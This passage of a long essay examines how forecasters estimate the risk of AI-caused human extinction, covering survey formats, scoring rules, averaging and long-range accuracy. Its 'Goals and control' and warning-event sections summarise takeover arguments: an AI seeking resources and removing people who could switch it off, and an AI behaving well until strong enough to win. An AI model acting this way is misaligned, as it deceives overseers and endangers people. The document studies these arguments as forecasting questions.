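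Taken on its own, the table exaggerates how much of the dispute is about speed, because it changes both the event and the time horizon. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median is about 170 times the sceptical one. For the broader set of harms by the same date, the ratio is less than five, and extending the deadline to a thousand years lowers it to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from asking about a less extreme event. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 20 to 27 with the broader set of harms, and shrinks to 10 only when the deadline is extended.

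The groups still disagree about whether AI will lead to extinction, and not just about how fast AI will change the world. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Their medians for people using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%, so the groups differ most over whether an AI would itself set out to kill everyone. The thousand-year totals don't show whether that gap would close over a longer period, because they combine extinction with a halved population and widespread misery. Three of the 11 sceptics also thought AI would never displace humans as the main force in the world, which seems to be a disagreement about more than speed.

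### Why long-range numbers come out low or high

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group, including Teshi, multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go right for humanity to survive. If extinction requires four steps with a 20% chance each, the risk is 0.16%, close to the sceptics' median. If survival requires three steps with a 93% chance each, the chance of survival is 80%, which leaves a 20% risk, the same as the concerned group's median.

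Both methods give the same answer when done properly. In practice, each biases the estimate toward the conclusion its user started with, because adding steps lowers the estimated risk in the first list and raises it in the second. A forecaster can guard against this by making both lists. If the first gives 0.16% and the second 20%, at least one contains a mistake.

#### Goals and control

The concerned group's main argument for treating extinction as the default was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to achieve if it has more resources and there are no people who can switch it off. Some participants added that developers have strong commercial reasons to hurry and no proven method of controlling an AI much more capable than they are. They also pointed to the many large mammals that died out after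 humans arrived.

The sceptics accepted that this could happen but didn't see why it was likely. They argued that only a small fraction of possible goals involve getting rid of humanity, and that violence takes resources and is risky for whoever uses it. An AI trained on human data might also absorb human values. Stella, a concerned participant, suggested another reason for optimism. If progress is smooth, there may be many AI systems of similar ability, and some would have an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over.

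The argument about possible goals seems weaker than the others, because instrumental convergence implies that even ordinary goals can give an AI a reason to remove people. How strong that reason is in real systems is an empirical question, and the sceptics were right in 2023 that the case was mostly theoretical.

#### Adaptation and warning events

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, even optimists accepted that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

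The panel expects warnings. Its experts thought the smaller AI disaster 62% likely by 2050, and if it happens, they think it is as likely as not to come by 2035. They also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

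A warning event could raise or lower the long-range forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. By their own answers, the sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group saw such events as a very bad sign after ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, the median concerned participant thought they would lower the risk, to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

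Both reactions make sense, because such deaths would be evidence that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled, but they might also frighten governments into acting. Governments need time to act, so the second effect is a better reason for a low forecast if AI progress is slow. It also requires the danger to appear at a small scale first, and an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give no such warning.

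#### Unforeseen paths

A sum over arrival years still covers only the routes to extinction that the forecaster has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI. Analysts can't assign probabilities to the many possible harms they haven't anticipated. They also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophe scenarios before trying to quantify them.

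The problem gets worse as the forecast gets longer. Someone who listed the threats to humanity in 1930 would probably have left out nuclear war, because physicists didn't discover fission until 1938. That omission would have made no difference to a forecast ending in 1935, but a forecast ending in 2000 would have missed the most important threat.

Blake, one of the sceptics, pointed out that overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug had also inspired well-reasoned predictions of disaster that didn't come true, and argued that the world is too complex for such theories. That is a good reason to lower the probability of any particular story about AI, but not to lower the total risk by as much, because a complex world can also produce disasters that nobody predicted. Unforeseen defences may appear too, and forecasters have no reliable way to tell which will matter more by 2100.

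## Recording and scoring very small probabilities

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%. The way an organiser asks forecasters for the probability of AI extinction can change the number they record more than four months of argument did in the 2022 tournament.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

To compare with that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, recruited through the online platform Prolific. When it asked for percentages, their median answers for 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

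The institute then surveyed the same sample again and gave respondents about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
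|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude, although the respondents had received no new information about AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds.

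There is some evidence that the examples affected people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the survey without its lowest reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no particular number in mind and only wanted to say that the risk was very small. People can use percentages in the same way. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and then put the risk at about 15%.

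At least one of the public's two answers, the percentage or the odds, is badly wrong, and both could be. The odds answer, 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes together, is 600 times lower than the tournament's experts and superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone, which was around 0.004% by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the odds format shows what people really think and that percentages inflate it.

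#### Whether experts would do the same

As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have been published since. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000. A drop of four orders of magnitude would turn the AI experts' 3% into about 1 in 330,000.

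The wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which AI researchers got one of two versions of each question about timing. One version asked for the year by which an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the other asked how likely it was within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the researchers' answers differed between them on every timing question, and the survey's organisers averaged over the versions. Most of those probabilities were far from zero, so the result doesn't show how much wording would change a very small one.

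#### The answers on offer

Identical wording doesn't guarantee similar answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Greenberg, each with more than 200 people from the online labour market Mechanical Turk. The question was the same, but the median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, a factor of 100,000. This can happen when nearly half of the people choose something around 1% or more, nearly half choose something close to zero, and few choose anything in between. A handful of people can then move the median from one group of answers to the other.

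Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to overstate it by a factor of 10,000.

A box in which people can type any number avoids that problem but has others. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people typed 0%, 50% or 100% more often than they chose those values on a visual scale, particularly if they were less comfortable with numbers. But a visual scale from 0% to 100% is too coarse for extinction by 2030. On a ten-centimetre scale, 1% is one millimetre from the end and one in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale, which gives every factor of ten the same length, would leave room for both. An organiser could also show forecasters each answer in the other format ("you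 wrote 0.5%, which is 1 in 200") and ask whether it still looks right.

### How far apart the individual answers are

The tournament's medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The AI experts' answers for AI extinction by 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude. For 2100, all but two of the 29 experts gave answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty, a range of three orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers for 2100 span about eleven orders of magnitude, excluding six who answered exactly zero.

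The experts' answers show the opposite pattern when viewed as percentages. Nearly all their 2030 answers look like zero, while their 2100 answers fill most of the scale. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on how the reader will use the number, as with the gap between superforecasters and experts. For example, with eight billion lives at risk, a probability of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, while one in a trillion means fewer than 0.01.

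Part of the spread in forecasts of extinction by 2030 probably comes from how people write very small probabilities. Two people who both think extinction by then is practically impossible may write 0.01% and 0.0000001%, and neither has ever had feedback on the difference. It's hard to believe anyone has evidence for a probability of one in a trillion, since even a tiny chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be larger than that.

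The margin of error of a median doesn't reflect any of this. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median is only about twice the lower end. The interval covers only where the median of such a group would fall, as one reader of the announcement explained to others who were surprised by its precision. It can be narrow if many people round to the same few numbers, even when the rest disagree widely.

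### Five forecasts and three headlines

If five forecasters give 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.5%, 2% and 20% for AI extinction by 2100, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 4.5%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.07%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the risk as one in 200, one in 22 or one in 1,400, depending on which of the three it used.

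Changing one forecast at a time shows what each average depends on.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.07% |
| Highest rises from 20% to 60% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.09% |
| Middle falls from 0.5% to 0.05% | 0.05% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| Lowest falls from one in a million to one in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0% |

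The mean is roughly the highest forecast divided by five. The geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest forecast, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other forecasts are. Analysts usually drop the zeros before calculating it, which removes the most sceptical people from the sample. The median isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, but here it is just one person's answer.

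The differences are nearly as large in real data. Among all the tournament's participants who gave a non-zero risk of AI extinction by 2100, the mean yearly risk is about 22 times the geometric mean, and the median lies between the two.

Which average to use depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of the five is right and you have no idea which, your probability should be the arithmetic mean, because there is a one in five chance that the risk is 20%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five have the same evidence and each misjudges it by a random factor, as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Long-range AI forecasts seem closer to the first case, since the two camps hold different theories of what AI will do. That is a reason to take the arithmetic mean seriously, but using it assumes that the forecaster at 20% deserves as much trust as each of the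 others.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reports that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, and that this can carry over to the group's average, which is another reason for caution about the mean. Mistakes near zero are also lopsided, because someone whose considered view is 0.01% can easily write a number five percentage points too high but at most 0.01 points too low. Averaging more people doesn't remove an error that they all make in the same direction. Organisers can best protect readers by publishing every individual answer, as the tournament's organisers did, so that anyone can recalculate the headline figure.

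### Why the score barely separates 1% from 0.01%

The usual way to settle whose numbers are better is to wait and keep score. In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues compare two proper scoring rules. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Then:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

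Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the event doesn't happen, f, the probability each gave to that outcome, is 0.99 for the first and 0.9999 for the second.

| Forecast | Brier, if nothing happens | Brier, if the event happens | Logarithmic, if nothing happens | Logarithmic, if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.9602 | −0.0101 | −4.61 |
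| 0.01% | 0.00000002 | 1.9996 | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

When nothing happens, the two Brier scores differ by 0.0002 on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. If one person gives 60% and another gives 40% to an event that then happens, their scores differ by 0.4, which is 2,000 times as much. A tournament that mixed both kinds of question would therefore rank people almost entirely by their forecasts on the ordinary questions.

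The logarithmic rule separates the two forecasters better, but mostly when the event occurs. Relative to the other forecaster, the person at 0.01% gains about 0.01 on each question where the event doesn't occur and loses 4.6 when it does, so one event cancels out the gains from more than 460 questions. Under the Brier rule, it cancels out the gains from about 200. Karger and colleagues favour the logarithmic rule for extreme risks partly because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity and can never recover, whereas the Brier penalty stops at 2.

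#### How many questions it would take

Suppose two forecasters answer the same long list of independent questions, one giving 1% to every question and the other 0.01%, and one of them is right about all of them. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that nothing happens in N questions is 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at N = 299. If the true rate is 0.01%, there is a 97% chance that nothing happens in 299 questions. So about 300 questions are enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. If anything happens, the evidence favors the forecaster who said 1%, and otherwise it favors the one who said 0.01%.

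By the same calculation, distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.0001% takes about 30,000 questions. It takes more if the questions are related, so that one war or technology could trigger many of the events together.

Nobody has 300 independent questions about AI extinction. Asking one a year would take 300 years, even if the yearly risk stayed constant, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt. A tournament can ask about other rare events instead, but past tournaments mostly avoided them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the competitions that identified the superforecasters used questions about events that the question writers considered 10% to 90% likely. The competitions included more than 400 of these questions over four years, and the superforecasters had a large advantage on them.

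Tetlock and his co-authors were replying to the statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for extreme events. They partly agreed. For statistical reasons, they expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how rare events must be before it stops being worthwhile. But they argue that Taleb's side also needs to estimate small probabilities, because a society trying to guard against every imaginable disaster has to decide which scenarios are too implausible to act on. This is a good reason to keep estimating small risks, but it gives no reason to think that a superforecaster's 0.01% is more accurate than an expert's 1%.

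A quicker test uses rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, bee stings or falling fridges. Researchers can ask different groups in different formats and see which answers come closest. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. The test can show whether people handle small numbers well, but not whether they understand AI.

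#### Whether to punish underestimates more

Some scholars want a scoring rule that penalises underestimating extinction risk more heavily than overestimating it, because underestimating it is so much worse. Karger and colleagues reject this. If forecasters know that low answers are penalised more heavily, they will report higher probabilities than they believe, and readers will no longer know what they really think. In Karger and colleagues' view, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% should report 0.1%, and the policymaker should then decide that this is too high. They hold this view even when politicians ignore any risk below 1%, because they would rather educate those politicians than mislead them.

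### Nobody collects after extinction

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster gets the score whatever happens. With extinction, that assumption fails. Suppose an organiser pays 1 − q² dollars if humanity survives, where q is the probability of extinction that the forecaster reported, and 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p would normally do best by reporting q = p. But a payment after extinction is worthless, so the expected reward is only:

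(1 − p) × (1 − q²)

This is highest at q = 0, whatever p is. Even a person who thinks extinction is 30% likely earns most by reporting zero.

Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017, earn points rather than money. One commenter advised everyone to "assign the lowest possible probability", because that would earn the most points if humans survived, and nobody would be around to care if they didn't. The commenter added that this was half a joke.

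Others replied that the advice makes little sense even for a selfish forecaster. One put the chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user still cares about the points at 15%. Multiplying these gives about a one in 11,000 chance that the points will matter to the user, so even the slightest wish to be accurate should outweigh them. Under the payment rule above, a forecaster who honestly reports 1% instead of zero also gives up only one ten-thousandth of a dollar. The temptation to misreport could be stronger on questions with nearer deadlines, because people expect to see their score, and for anyone competing for rank, because tiny differences count.

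Bets have a similar weakness. A sceptic could give a worried person $100 now, to be repaid with a premium if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a worried person who thinks extinction is 1% likely should agree to repay up to $101.01, and a sceptic who thinks it is 0.01% likely should ask for at least $100.01. These amounts differ by only one dollar, which is much less than the ordinary interest on $100 over several decades. *Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?* raises the general problem and suggests looking for an underlying question on which the same two people disagree moderately, such as 20% against 60%.

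### Metaculus's direct and chained questions

If forecasters were lowering their answers to gain points, the direct question might give a lower figure than a chain of related ones. In November 2025 the direct question stood at 1%, from about 1,700 forecasters. Two neighbouring questions supply parts of a chain:

- a 35% chance that the population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100 (413 forecasters)
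- a 22% chance that, if the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years (44 forecasters)

The chain also needs the probability that a 10% fall in population continues to below 400 million, about 5% of today's population. Metaculus has separate forecasts by cause, such as AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens. In September 2023 these added up to 12.7% for a fall of 10% and 3.7% for a fall of 95%, so about 29% of the smaller disasters would become the larger kind. The chain then gives 0.35 × 0.29 × 0.22, or 2.2%, more than twice the direct answer of 1%. It would give 1% if only about 13% of the smaller disasters went that far.

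However, starting from the forecasts by cause gives 3.7% × 22%, or 0.8%, which agrees well with the direct question. The conflict is therefore mostly between the 35% forecast of a 10% fall from any cause and the 12.7% total for the listed causes. When a reader compared similar totals in an earlier year, Metaculus replied that the questions cover different things. The general question covers a decline for any reason, including unlisted ones, and different people forecast on each question. The figures used here are also two years apart.

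The extinction questions differ too. If the population collapsed in 2095 and the last person died in 2110, the 22% question would count it as extinction but the question about 2100 would not. Metaculus users also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100, twice their figure for extinction from any cause. The two figures could be consistent, because a few thousand survivors might recover, and rounding could explain the rest of the gap, since 1.4% appears as 1% and 1.6% as 2%. These figures show that whole percentages are too coarse for this subject, but they don't prove that anyone was gaming the system or contradicting themselves.

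### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median, so they can be rewarded before the outcome of an extinction question is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, uses game theory to explore whether the method also encourages honest answers.

In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who switched alone would lose the prize. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. Then they can match her only by doing it too.

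This solution also assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. That is untrue for AI extinction, since the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after four months. To score well, a careful forecaster who expects the other team to say 0.38% should write something close to that, even if her own analysis gives 10%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy a bias they expect in others, but answer that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated. Those records, however, come from questions in the middle of the probability range. They also worry about private information, such as an untranslated article that only one person has read, and propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.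 Large teams work for facts that anyone would accept on seeing them, but help much less with an unusual argument that most people on the other team have read and rejected.

The method can therefore reward agreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which lowered their reciprocal scores. Those lower scores are weak evidence of whether they misjudged AI.

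The 2021 paper proposes prizes that shrink with the squared distance between a forecast and the other team's median, which works poorly for small probabilities. If that median is 0.38%, a guess of 0.01% misses by 0.37 percentage points and a guess of 1% misses by 0.62, so the lower guess earns almost three times as much. Yet the lower guess is too low by a factor of 38, while the higher one is too high by a factor of less than three. Using the distance between logarithms instead would reverse the result and give forecasters a reason to care whether the other team's answer is one in a thousand or one in a million.

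## Testing long-range forecasts with questions that resolve soon

Nobody can yet score the forecasts about 2100 made in the 2022 tournament, but the same people also made forecasts about 2024 and 2025, which can now be checked. If people who are right about the next three years also tend to be right about the rest of the century, a short record would show whose extinction forecasts deserve more trust. The organisers included short-range questions partly for this reason.

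### Three years of results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. (The total of 172 presumably counts each deadline of the 59 questions separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

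Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the probabilities they gave to what happened show.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
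| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as one forecaster and multiply the probabilities it gave the four outcomes, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent. But they probably share a cause, since language models improved at reasoning faster than either group expected. If we count them as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by a factor of two or three.

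On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in the technology they study.

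Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

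A rule that predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero for 2100. Such a rule can be right for decades and then completely wrong in the year extinction happens.

### Why accuracy so far doesn't settle the dispute about 2100

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not tend to give either high or low forecasts of extinction risk.

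Given this result, neither sceptics nor worried people can claim that those with the best short-run scores in the tournament tended to share their view. Short-run skill may still help with long-range questions. The institute could only compare accuracy with the size of people's forecasts for 2100, because nobody knows how accurate those forecasts are.

Suppose the right long-run forecast is 3%, the best short-run forecasters all say 3%, and the worst are split evenly between 0.3% and 30%. Short-run accuracy would then predict long-run accuracy very well. But the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts would be zero on a logarithmic scale, because the bad forecasts lie equally far on both sides of 3%. An analyst would have to check whether the more accurate participants agree with one another more closely to detect this pattern.

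Luck may also hide a real correlation between skill and concern about AI. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure one person's skill precisely, especially since several are closely related and most participants did not answer all of them. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, which chance alone can easily produce in a sample of 169 people.

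The most important limitation is probably that the questions can miss what forecasters disagree about. A forecast of benchmark scores tests whether someone understands the speed of AI progress. But in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned and sceptical groups mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, and disagreed about what it would do afterwards. Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what very capable AI would do.

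The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which the superforecasters thought 1% likely and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters' probability for it will have been only slightly higher, 99% against 91%. Other questions cover research spending, employment and software's share of the US economy. These bear more directly than benchmarks on how AI gains influence, but they don't test whether it would use that influence against people.

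### Why the most worried participants were extreme only about the distant future

As the first section described, the tournament's most worried participants gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Karger and colleagues attribute both findings to the long wait for feedback, which leaves people freer to look only for evidence that confirms their views. This would also explain why four months of argument changed so few minds.

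Forecasters could also give low short-term and high long-term probabilities without being biased. As the sections on converting and estimating risks described, they may believe that the danger comes from a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 2022, someone who expected AGI in the 2040s and thought it very dangerous should have given a low probability of disaster by 2024 and a high one by 2100. A perfectly careful person with the same beliefs would have done so even knowing they would be scored every week.

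The two explanations lead to different predictions as AGI seems to get closer. If worried people make extreme long-range forecasts because feedback is far off, their forecasts for the next year or two should stay moderate. If they make them because of when they expect AGI to arrive, their short-range forecasts should rise.

Recent statements fit the second prediction better. In September 2026 Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance of losing control of AI within a year, and Evan Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Both can expect to live long enough to be embarrassed if their forecasts look wrong. But neither made his forecast in a scored tournament, and two prominent researchers may not resemble the worried participants of 2022.

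The rival explanation also doesn't account for one finding, because expecting AGI in the 2040s gives nobody a reason to think that everyone else is worried too. People often overestimate how many others share their opinions, and the tournament's participants may have done so whether or not their own forecasts were reasonable. Both explanations may be partly right.

### How accuracy changes over longer periods

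The best direct evidence on forecasts over decades comes from a small side project of Philip Tetlock's early research on expert judgment. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists to forecast world politics over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last questions resolved in 2022.

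One set of questions was about which countries would test and declare nuclear weapons, and the other was about which borders would change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The event in question happened within 25 years for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

The researchers measured accuracy by how well people separated events that happened from those that didn't. The "area under the curve" is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The figures come from a follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

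| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

So long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless, but accuracy falls much faster in some subjects than in others. By another measure, the Brier score, error grew 2.5 times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. On average, specialists gave the three countries that did go nuclear, India, Pakistan and North Korea, a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that didn't.

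Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that specialists help most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain technology and political motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many different local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Spain at once.

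The first steps toward AI extinction resemble nuclear proliferation, since developers need chips, electricity and research staff that outsiders can count. The later steps, such as how an AI system forms its goals and how governments react, are more like border change because they have no list of known requirements. Forecasters also have no past AI takeover to study, while proliferation specialists in 1988 could look at several countries that had already built bombs.

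The study has other limits, many of which the researchers acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. The score of 0.97 depends on three countries, two of which count twice because both surveys asked about them. History could also easily have turned out differently. The specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that Iran would become a declared nuclear power within 25 years. The researchers found that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage.

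The answer scale is an even bigger problem for extinction forecasts. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were 0%. The study shows that people can sometimes rank distant dangers correctly, but not whether they can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

#### Older forecasts and shorter ones

We learn less from other historical records. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts of ten years or more to help Open Philanthropy judge how far to trust the forecasts behind its grants. Many were too vague to judge. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of accuracy for "reliable".

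Other forecasts were precise but gave no probability, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Forecasters usually had little reason to try hard, and later researchers had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too.

Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of expert predictions in his early research "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes cite his work as proof that forecasting fails after a few years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from Tetlock's statement.

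The later tournaments that identified the superforecasters mostly used questions that resolved within six months. Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review reproduces a chart from these tournaments that covers forecasts made up to about a year before a question closed. At 375 days, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but a year is too short to support a confident extrapolation to 2100.

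#### Why long-range questions can look easier

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2022), analysed a larger data set of more than 40,000 forecasts from each of two public websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between one day and ten years before the outcome. Surprisingly, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no relation to its error. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus, where longer-range forecasts were very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were very slightly better.

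This is because people ask different questions about the distant future. A five-year question might be about whether a country will still exist, and a one-week question about whether a close vote will pass. Differences in accuracy between them reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the effect of time. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate, as expected.

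Attempts to find the point at which forecasts become no better than guesses failed. For PredictionBook, the estimate was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. niplav later warned that the analysis had contained large mistakes and might still contain some. The comparison within questions is the most believable part, since its only claim is that people forecast better when they know more.

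A good record on five-year questions doesn't show that someone is good at long-range forecasting, because the questions may have been easy. It would be more informative to ask the same people questions on one subject with several deadlines and check how quickly each person's accuracy falls as the deadlines get later. The tournament's organisers will be able to do this in a limited way after 2030.

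### Finding short-range questions that matter for 2100

Researchers can look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about extinction, rather than asking who forecasts well in general. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for doing this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that would substantially change it.

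The events form a tree because an interviewee can say what would matter next if the first event happens or if it doesn't. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction after a "yes" or a "no".

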